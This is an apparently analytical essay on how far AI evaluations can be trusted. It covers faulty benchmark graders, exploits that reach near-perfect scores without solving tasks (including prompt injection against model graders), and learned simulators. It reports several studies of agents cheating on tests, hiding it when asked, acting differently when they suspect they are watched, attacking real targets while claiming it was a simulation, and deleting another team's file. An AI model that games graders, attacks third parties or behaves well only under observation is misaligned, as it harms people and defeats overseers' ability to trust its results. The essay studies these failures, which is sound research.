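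The researchers suggest that the model was engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial. The date was correct, so an agent that expects a different year can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate clock.

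Anthropic initially gave a more charitable explanation of its own incidents, saying in July that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the results of individual actions without the surrounding history. In Anthropic's replays, clearer hints that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, although unambiguous evidence made it stop.

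AISI's replay began after the model had chosen its target and prepared the code, so it measures willingness to continue an attack rather than to start one. AISI also counted preparation as continuing. The added statements were false in the replay, where nobody could be harmed, so a model that ignored them because it had noticed the simulation would have been right about its situation.

### What a suspicious model's behaviour can tell us

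A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated or that someone is testing its conduct, and these suspicions can bias a result in opposite directions. If the model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, the test overstates how often it would attack a real one. The test understates the danger if the model behaves well because it thinks the examiners are watching. Both effects can occur in the same run.

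Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in a larger test, also simulated, with 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, then measured whether it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The newer Claude models did so in one per cent of runs or fewer.

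How much these figures tell us about unsuspecting behaviour depends on how often the models were suspicious. Let *q* be the share of runs in which a model suspects something, *a* its attack rate in those runs and *u* its attack rate in the rest. The measured rate is

*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*u*

Even if *a* is unknown, it must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the possible values of *u*. The last column below gives these limits for the published totals.

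| Model | Measured attack rate | Sign of suspicion | Share of runs with that sign | Possible attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test | 2% | 59–61% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | It identified an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% | 27–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated | 89% | 0–100% |

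For Mythos 5, the answer depends heavily on how the researchers measure suspicion. Asking the model afterwards may prompt a suspicion it did not have while working, but its written reasoning may also omit one it did have. For GPT-6 Astra, the totals are consistent with attacks in none, some or all of the remaining 11 per cent of runs. Even a precise attack rate for those runs might not apply elsewhere, because scenarios that seem realistic to a model may differ in other ways from those that don't.

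The same problem affects the apparent improvement in newer Claude models, which attacked less often than Mythos 5 but mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often. AISI therefore can't say how much of the drop in attacks came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic thinks changes in training helped, and cites an experiment in which more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. That is some evidence for its explanation, though the models could have recognised that test too.

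In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Those runs are still worth counting, because Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same statement while acting on the real internet.

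AISI recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right to me, provided nobody treats the measured rate as a forecast of how often the model would attack real people. Models sometimes make the same mistake during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of cases, or about one in 130, during real use inside the company.

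Connecting a test to the real internet would remove the fake responses that arouse suspicion, but it would also expose strangers to the agent and let in outside information. Anthropic says that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is building controls that allow selected connections. Testers have to imitate more of the outside world as these controls block more of it.

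## How far do faulty tasks and graders move AI agents' scores?

A grader can be wrong even when the environment is sealed off from the internet. A coding agent working honestly in a closed sandbox can fail because the tests require something nobody asked for, or pass with a bug only half fixed because no test covers the rest.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests agents on 500 real software bugs. The instructions for each task are the text of a bug report filed with an open-source project. The container, a packaged copy of an operating system and everything the project needs, holds the code as it stood before the fix. The agent has tools to read and edit files and run commands in the container. When the agent finishes, the harness applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other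 passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the fix broke nothing else. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it passes.

The number of tasks in a benchmark can depend on the computers that run it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers, so its scores and a developer's may come from slightly different sets of tasks.

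### Errors that cancel in the total

A grader makes a false rejection when it fails correct work and a false acceptance when it passes wrong work. Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have sound tests. Ten have tests that fail every solution because they require a function name that isn't in the instructions. The other ten have tests so weak that they pass anything an agent submits. Agent A always submits something, even if it hasn't fixed the bug. When Agent B is stuck, it submits nothing and reports that it failed.

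| Tasks | A solves | A passes | B solves | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with sound tests | 52 | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| 10 that reject everything | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 that accept everything | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 62 | 62 | 58 |

B solves four more tasks than A but scores four points lower on the benchmark. Their average score is 60, which is also the average number of tasks they solve, so the overall pass rate looks correct.

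The order changes because A and B behave differently when they are stuck. If the faults affected both agents in the same way, the ranking would survive. Let *t* be the share of tasks an agent really solves, *r* the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution and *a* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

measured score = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

With *r* and *a* both at 10 per cent, true scores of 58 and 62 are measured as 56.4 and 59.6, so the gap narrows but B stays ahead.

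The formula also shows that the same faults raise weak agents' scores and lower strong agents' scores. When *r* equals *a*, the dividing line is solving half the tasks. An agent that solves 90 per cent of them would score 82 per cent. Developers therefore tend to notice false rejections when scores stop rising.

### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

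They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, which the original programmer chose while writing the fix, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions left out. For example, a programmer on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in one change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

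OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, where false rejections are concentrated, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. The true share across the benchmark is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the other 362. This selection also made false acceptances hard to find, because o3 would have passed any task whose tests accepted almost anything, and the engineers would never have seen it.

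If those 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's progress in the previous six months. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django. The instructions don't explicitly ask for it, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added it. OpenAI then showed that models from three developers could reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

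OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it audited later in the year. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

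If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, but the best model passed about 587. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the lower count. Some broken tasks can be passed because their tests are weak and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That is too few to account for all 105, so the model presumably also met some unstated requirements, either by guessing well or by remembering the original code.

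A score of 80.3 per cent on this benchmark may therefore be too high or too low. The model may not have earned some of its passes, and some of its failures may not have been its fault, but the audit does not show how many there are of each. The reviewers also saw only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may contain faults that the filter missed.

### Auditing thousands of tasks by machine

Having six engineers review each task is too expensive for most benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 instead. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, checks a task's instructions, environment and tests for conflicts between them. For example, the instructions might require an agent to search a project's history with git when git isn't installed in the container, or a test might reject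 a correct answer because it lacks a final line break.

The system examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported that 25.7 per cent had a major fault, defined as one that makes the task unsolvable. The rates were lowest for mathematics (13.2 per cent) and coding (14.1 per cent). The rate was highest for tests of safety and alignment (42.2 per cent), which often rely on another language model or a complicated marking scheme to judge the answers.

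Experts who checked 56 of the AI auditor's major findings fully agreed with 73 per cent and at least partly agreed with 91 per cent. If the 73 per cent rate held for every benchmark, closer to 19 per cent of tasks would have a real major fault. But the auditor also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, had independently listed in their own tasks.

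Removing the flagged tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and it changed some rankings. Dropping any group of hard tasks raises the average, so the increase is limited evidence that faults had held scores down. For the comparison of rankings, the auditor had also read records of agents attempting the tasks, so it could have mistaken an agent's failure for a fault in the task, though the paper includes a statistical test meant to rule this out. Repairing the tasks and running the same agents again would give more convincing evidence. Researchers have done this on a small scale with mistranslated problems in Lean.

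*AgentSuite* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats many faults as disagreements between parts of a task. Its auditing system, COBA, compares the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules, first with fixed checks and then with a language model. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest flight when the booking tool lists one at $90 but the expected answer names another at $110. Each part looks reasonable until it is compared with the others. The paper reports that COBA agrees closely with expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change an evaluation's outcome.

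Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how a Stanford team used statistics to find benchmark questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong. A language model then assessed those questions and passed the doubtful ones to people. Across nine benchmarks, 84 per cent of the flagged questions had real flaws. One grader expected "$5" and marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. Correcting one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

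The Stanford article says up to 5 per cent of items are invalid, although it is unclear whether "items" means questions or whole benchmarks. This figure doesn't contradict the 26 per cent from Auto Benchmark Audit or the 30 per cent for SWE-bench Pro, because the three audits covered different tests and used different thresholds for a serious fault.

Most of these methods are better at finding false rejections than false acceptances, because a failure prompts someone to investigate. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and others that searched directly for weak tests and found them in 5.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. That study counted tests too weak to catch honest mistakes, so an agent that tried to fool the grader might pass many more tasks.

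### Near-perfect scores without solving anything

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how high an agent could score without doing any of the work. Their program, BenchJack, directs an AI coding agent to study a benchmark's code, look for eight classes of flaw and build an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official program and can use only information and actions that a model would have during a real test.

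| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | The work being graded can contain instructions to a language model that grades it |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for certain words and ignores their meaning |
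| Gaps in evaluation logic | The scoring rules reward something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require |

The team ran BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing, desktop work and other computer tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. Without solving any tasks, the exploits scored close to 100 per cent on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The tenth, AgentBench, combines several kinds of task, and no single exploit worked on all of them.

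The number of flaws is a poor guide to how much a score could move. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. In a 500-task benchmark, 50 flaws that each affect one task could add at most 10 percentage points, while one flaw in the shared grader could add 100. A nine-line exploit defeated nearly all of SWE-bench Verified.

Even specialists can confuse false acceptance with false rejection. The BenchJack paper cites OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported that the tests rejected correct ones.

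The team then had a second AI agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked, but when BenchJack searched again it usually found new ones. The exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena (web browsing) and OSWorld (desktop work). Up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced that share to below 10 per cent in all four, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld.

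SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute such failures to the basic design of some benchmarks, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place. A patch can block one route to the grader, but others remain until someone moves the grader out of the agent's reach.

A result of zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a stronger attacker might. Repairs also make a grader stricter, so a benchmark's maintainers would need to check afterwards that it still accepts known correct solutions. These repairs don't fix badly written tasks either. Even if SWE-bench Pro became almost impossible to exploit, its instructions could still leave out what its tests require.

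### How often agents cheat

BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and instructions to cheat on it, while a model being tested is normally just asked to complete a task. BenchJack's near-perfect scores show how much cheating could raise a result, but they do not show that any model on a public leaderboard cheated.

The effect on a score can be small even when a model uses a flaw often. IQuest-Coder-V1 had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, according to the BenchJack paper, but its score fell only 5.2 points when its developer closed the leak.

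On some tests the effect is much larger. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited the record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average under ordinary instructions, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system. The average was 26.1 per cent when only passes without cheating were counted, which is probably somewhat below what the models could have achieved had they not cheated.

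Earlier audits of similar tasks had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one that detected it in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts and another, by the US government, that detected it in 0.3 per cent of all logs. Kouremetis's own figure is about 15 per cent of all attempts, some fifty times the government's rate. The models, their access and how auditors looked for cheating all differed, so the change can't be attributed to newer models alone.

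Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately did not stop the cheating. A stronger warning, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Kouremetis also reports that the warnings made four models cheat more. However, each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so one or two extra cases among 23 attempts could be chance.

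The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the task's permitted scope as cheating, whether or not it works. AISI used a language model to search the records for such actions, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the search can miss some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, which suggests that training matters more than ability. When asked afterwards, models often did not admit what they had done.

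These attempts should have had little effect on AISI's published scores, because its staff read the transcripts and exclude successful cheats. The same model could get an inflated score on a leaderboard that uses only an automatic grader.

How a task describes success also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round. An agent could reasonably read that instruction as permission to aim for the tests, so the rate may not apply when instructions ask for working software. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent went on to cheat. In tests where agents share their work, faulty passes would therefore come in clusters, and the usual error bars, which treat each attempt as independent, would be too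 narrow.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

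Differences this large could change a ranking, as they did for agents A and B. Suppose two agents can each solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's tasks honestly, and every task has a flaw they could use instead. If the first agent used the flaw on 0.8 per cent of the tasks it couldn't solve, it would score 60.3 per cent. If the second did so on 62.8 per cent, it would score 85.1 per cent.

That calculation is an illustration, because nobody has shown that Gray Swan's rates apply to other benchmarks. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that would not raise a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That is a serious failure in an assistant, but we can infer little from it about how inflated the agent's coding score is.

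Most of these studies rely on a person or a language model to spot cheating in a long record. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. But planted shortcuts may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so this method is better for comparing models than for estimating how much past scores were inflated.

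Fairly simple changes to an environment can prevent much of the cheating. In the experiments with shortcuts that Thaman describes, basic hardening lowered the cheating rate from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

### A counter that was 125 times too high

Sometimes the agent does nothing wrong and the task is clear, but the program records the wrong number. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, found several such errors in their own work. They had simulated electric vehicles in the Moroccan cities of Rabat and Tangier to compare five methods, three of them using reinforcement learning, for assigning vehicles to charging stations.

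One statistic was meant to count how often a station turned a vehicle away. The program added one to the count for every simulated second a vehicle waited, so a two-minute wait counted as 120 rejections. In one set of runs in Rabat, the program recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 vehicles had set out. The count was therefore at least 125 times too high. The simulation never crashed, and the other results looked normal.

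The inflation depended on how long vehicles waited, so dividing every count by 125 would not have corrected the results. Averaged over runs, counts were inflated 94 to 103 times for four of the methods in Rabat, but only 9 to 12.5 times in Tangier. Anyone comparing the two cities would have seen a difference about ten times too large. The program also penalized the learning agents each time it added to the count, so their training data filled up with near copies of the same event.

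Another error almost removed the detour penalty from the reward. At the end of a charging trip, the program was meant to subtract the detour in metres divided by 10,000, which is 0.325 for a detour of 3,250 metres. But for the two agents that used neural networks, the program had already divided the distance by 6,500, the figure it used for Rabat, to get 0.5. Dividing again by 10,000 gave a penalty of only 0.00005. A simpler learning agent received the distance in metres and got the full penalty, so the agents being compared had been trained towards different goals.

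The team had also given each pair of runs the same random seed to make the comparisons fair. However, the agents' exploratory moves and the stations' breakdowns drew on the same stream of random numbers. An agent that used more numbers changed which ones were left for the stations, so two runs with the same seed had different breakdowns. This happened in all 42 pairs the team checked.

Moumni and colleagues then made 56 new runs to test whether separating the two streams would change an earlier conclusion about two versions of the reward. They found no significant effect, but their test could not have detected an effect of any size. With seven pairs of runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016, and because they made eight comparisons, they required a value below 0.00625 for the strongest result. Even without correcting for the number of comparisons, the smallest p-value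 was 0.22, so a large effect seems unlikely. Moumni and colleagues say that the result doesn't prove the two set-ups equivalent.

When the team later regenerated the benchmark with these errors fixed, it found new ones. In one, vehicles that had finished charging never left, so the stations stayed full through 585 consecutive rows of results. The team noticed this only by comparing the agents' records with the traffic simulator's vehicle counts.

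## What changes when the simulator is itself a learned model?

The faulty rejection counter in the electric-vehicle simulator was in a few lines of code, so the developers could find and correct it for every later run. Some newer simulators use a neural network to produce what happens next, so they have no such lines to correct.

A learned world model is a network trained on recordings of an environment to predict what follows each action. It predicts observations, rewards and the end of an episode, so it can generate whole episodes without the real environment (*DreamTest*, 2026). A language-model simulator is a general-purpose model given written instructions to simulate a customer, a hospital's software or an entire city.

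The rules a learned simulator follows are spread across its network's parameters, where nobody can read them. A tester can compare samples of the network's behaviour with a specification, but can't check the rules themselves. The network may also treat the same situation differently each time.

### Fireballs that go out

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) includes an early example of an agent exploiting its own learned model. The experiment used a scenario from *VizDoom*, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

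The training data came from 10,000 games of *Doom* in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current frame, the player's action and its memory of the game so far. This second network can stand in for *Doom* because each prediction can serve as the starting point for the next. An evolutionary search then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers to survive in the imitation before it played the real game.

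In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or put out fireballs that were already forming. Neither works in *Doom*. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that a controller searching for high scores ends up in situations unlike those in the recordings, and that the network's predictions are wrong in those situations. The controller also received the predicting network's memory as an input, which is rather like letting a player read the game engine's internal state.

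To make exploits less reliable, they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

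At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did. Every controller therefore scored about 2,100, which is nearly perfect, and the search couldn't select for the ability to dodge. In the real game, the resulting controller scored slightly worse than a player who moves at random, who averages 210. It had learned nothing because the learned game contained no danger, so strictly speaking it hadn't exploited anything.

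The controller that scored highest in the real *Doom* had trained in a learned version that was harder than the game itself. But Ha and Schmidhuber could only find the right temperature, 1.15, by testing controllers in the real game. For more complicated tasks, they recommend repeatedly having the trained controller play the real game to collect new recordings, then retraining the network on them.

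Networks that run on their own predictions can also fail to reproduce places they have already shown. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested four world models with an agent that wandered through generated rooms. When the agent returned to a room, the model had to use earlier frames to predict what the room looked like. All four could do this when the earlier frames were real, but two lost almost all of this ability once the history included frames they had predicted themselves. A test that always supplied real frames would have missed the problem.

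World models can also help test trained agents. *DreamTest* uses one to search for starting conditions in which an agent will fail. A tester can confirm a predicted failure by running the agent from those conditions in the real environment, but this check would miss failures that the model doesn't predict.

### A simulator trained against a critic

World models usually learn by reducing their average prediction error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues that this is the wrong goal if agents are going to train inside the model. Suppose a television in the background shows static. The static is very hard to predict and has no effect on the task, yet a small network may use much of its capacity on it and neglect a rare step that an agent could exploit, like the shelf corner in the warehouse example. The paper proposes a different goal:

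choose the simulator *M̂* that minimises the largest value, over all policies π, of | *V*(π, *M*) − *V*(π, *M̂*) |

Here *V*(π, *M*) is the policy's average total reward in the real environment *M*, and *V*(π, *M̂*) is its average total reward in the simulator *M̂*. The aim is to make the largest gap between these two values, across policies, as small as possible.

Nobody can try every policy, so the practical method uses three networks. The first is the simulator, which predicts the next state. The second is a critic, which learns to give real next states higher values than simulated ones. The gap between the two values estimates the simulator's error at that point. The third is the policy of an error-seeking agent like the one described earlier, with this gap as its reward. The agent acts in the real environment, the simulator retrains on the resulting data, and the cycle repeats.

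In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a wall through a narrow gap where a strong wind blew downwards. Random exploration rarely reached the gap, so the first simulator didn't predict the wind properly. The critic found the largest errors around the wall and the gap, and the next rounds of data came mostly from there. The final simulator reproduced the wind.

The researchers also tried five robot-control tasks in which the training data deliberately contained few difficult moments, such as a foot hitting the ground. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced prediction error in those moments by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On a swinging pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in difficult moments fell from 0.178 to 0.081. Choosing a simulator by average accuracy would have meant picking the one that was worse for training.

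In another test, new agents trained entirely inside the finished simulators and then moved to the real tasks. Agents from the critic-trained simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while agents from ordinary simulators failed on three. However, the two methods differed in both how they collected data and how the simulator learned from it, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

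All of these "real" environments were computer simulations. In the prediction tests, the method could also obtain the true result of any action from any position, which is impossible with a physical robot. A policy that searches for the simulator's worst errors might damage the robot.

### A language model in place of a program

Many jobs have no public software in which to test an agent. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to simulate the software. The model receives rules in ordinary English, a list of the tools that the agent can call, a starting state and notes on how the state should change, for example that the number of free hotel rooms falls after each booking. Whenever the agent calls a tool, the model writes the reply. Only the conversation stores the state. The benchmark has 382 tasks from 100 kinds of work, including emergency triage, customs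 processing and fish farming.

Hu and colleagues tested eight agents with three models as the simulator to find out how much the choice of simulator matters. Their reference was Gemini 3 Flash, which they had used to build the tasks.

| Model playing the environment | Average share of tasks completed | Pairs of agents in the same order as with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | Reference |
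| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 63.4% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% | 21 of 28 |

GPT-5.2 ranked first among the eight agents but last among the three simulators. In one of the three failures Hu and colleagues describe, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2, as the simulator, invented two extra empty rooms. The agent reasonably used one of them, and the grader failed it for not using the vacated room.

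In the second case, an urgent ticket needed a database specialist, and GPT-5.2 left the only suitable person off the staff list. In the third, it refused to authorise a return because the return period had expired, although the task's instructions didn't include that check.

The published records make the last two cases less clear-cut. In the failed ticket run, the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and the missing specialist was tier 2, so leaving that person out may have been correct. The order in the return task did have a 30-day return period. GPT-5.2 seems to have invented today's date (2026, for a delivery in 2023) rather than the rule. When the specification is written in English, it isn't always obvious whether the simulator or the agent broke it.

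Hu and colleagues conclude that rankings are reliable if the simulator is good enough, and say that the four pairs that Qwen and Gemini ordered differently were mid-ranked agents with similar scores. But one of those pairs, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, differed by about ten points with Gemini (64.1 and 53.9 per cent), though only by about two with Qwen (52.4 and 54.7 per cent). Even the poor simulator kept three-quarters of the pairs in order, but random orderings would keep half on average.

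The comparison also favours Gemini. The researchers discarded tasks that no agent could solve in Gemini's version of the world, but did not do this for the other two. Some of GPT-5.2's low average may therefore come from tasks that depend on details Gemini happened to supply. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence about real hospitals, since both may have learned the same errors about how hospitals work.

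In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues instructed the simulator to introduce occasional faults, and silent faults lowered agents' performance more than obvious ones. Across nine agents, obvious faults such as timeouts lowered the average completion rate from 67.5 to 62.6 per cent. Replies with missing data and no warning lowered it to 53.4 per cent.

### Predicting what code would do

A language model's replies are easier to check when it imitates software that exists. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran each one to get the correct result. They gave seven language models the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and every change to the stored data.

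The models predicted the stored data correctly at least 99 per cent of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it changed something. Letting them reason before answering raised the second figure to between 19 and 25 per cent. A quarter of the calls changed nothing, so a program that always predicted "no change" would have scored 25 per cent overall, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven models.

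In a bigger set of examples, accuracy fell sharply as more items changed. The models were right 53 to 81 per cent of the time when one item changed, 22 to 39 per cent when two changed, and at most 6 per cent when five changed. Each question started from the correct state, whereas errors in a real simulation would carry over from one step to the next. If a simulator gets 81 per cent of steps right and its errors are independent, it has about a 12 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

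An agent would not see many of the mistakes. When four of the models got the data wrong in calls that changed three or more items, they still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. An agent would read that its booking had succeeded and might only find out several steps later that the simulator had no record of it.

Models also made up reasons to refuse valid requests. One call recorded three wildlife sightings at different times and places. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them because they treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. The tool's code contained no such checks, so the models had apparently relied on what similar software usually does.

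The test is stricter than most simulations need. Some tools store the exact time they run, which no model could work out from the code. An answer with the wrong second counts as a failure, even though the error might make no difference to an agent. Liu and colleagues don't say how many failures were harmless in this way. They also trained a small model specifically for the task, and it scored 45.3 per cent, slightly more than the best general-purpose model.

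### Customers who are too helpful

Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model as the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used example, the simulated customer chats with an agent that can change flight bookings or shop orders, and the grader checks the database at the end. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reran τ-bench's 165 tasks with 451 people as customers and compared them with 31 simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026).

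The simulated customers were more cooperative than human customers. They tended to give all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without objecting when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier and raised agents' success rates above those with human customers. The simulated customers also rated the service more generously.

Zhou and colleagues used an index from 0 to 100, combining six measures, to score how closely simulated customers resemble people. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

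A model that imitates users poorly can still give roughly the right success rate for an agent. GPT-4o, playing the user, scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. But when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. The people were paid to act out a written request, so they may have behaved differently from customers who had really missed a flight.

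Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing the model that plays the customer can move an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so an overall average could hide both errors. The simulated customers were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

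Those studies test whether simulated customers resemble people, which is validation. *UserProxyBench* (2026) addresses verification by scoring whether the simulated customer follows its instructions. If the customer gives away information too early, makes up facts or ends the conversation too soon, the agent is no longer doing the intended task, even though the final score may look normal. Some developers now also train agents against simulated customers, and those agents might never learn to deal with an annoyed customer.

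### Two lamps in Cairo

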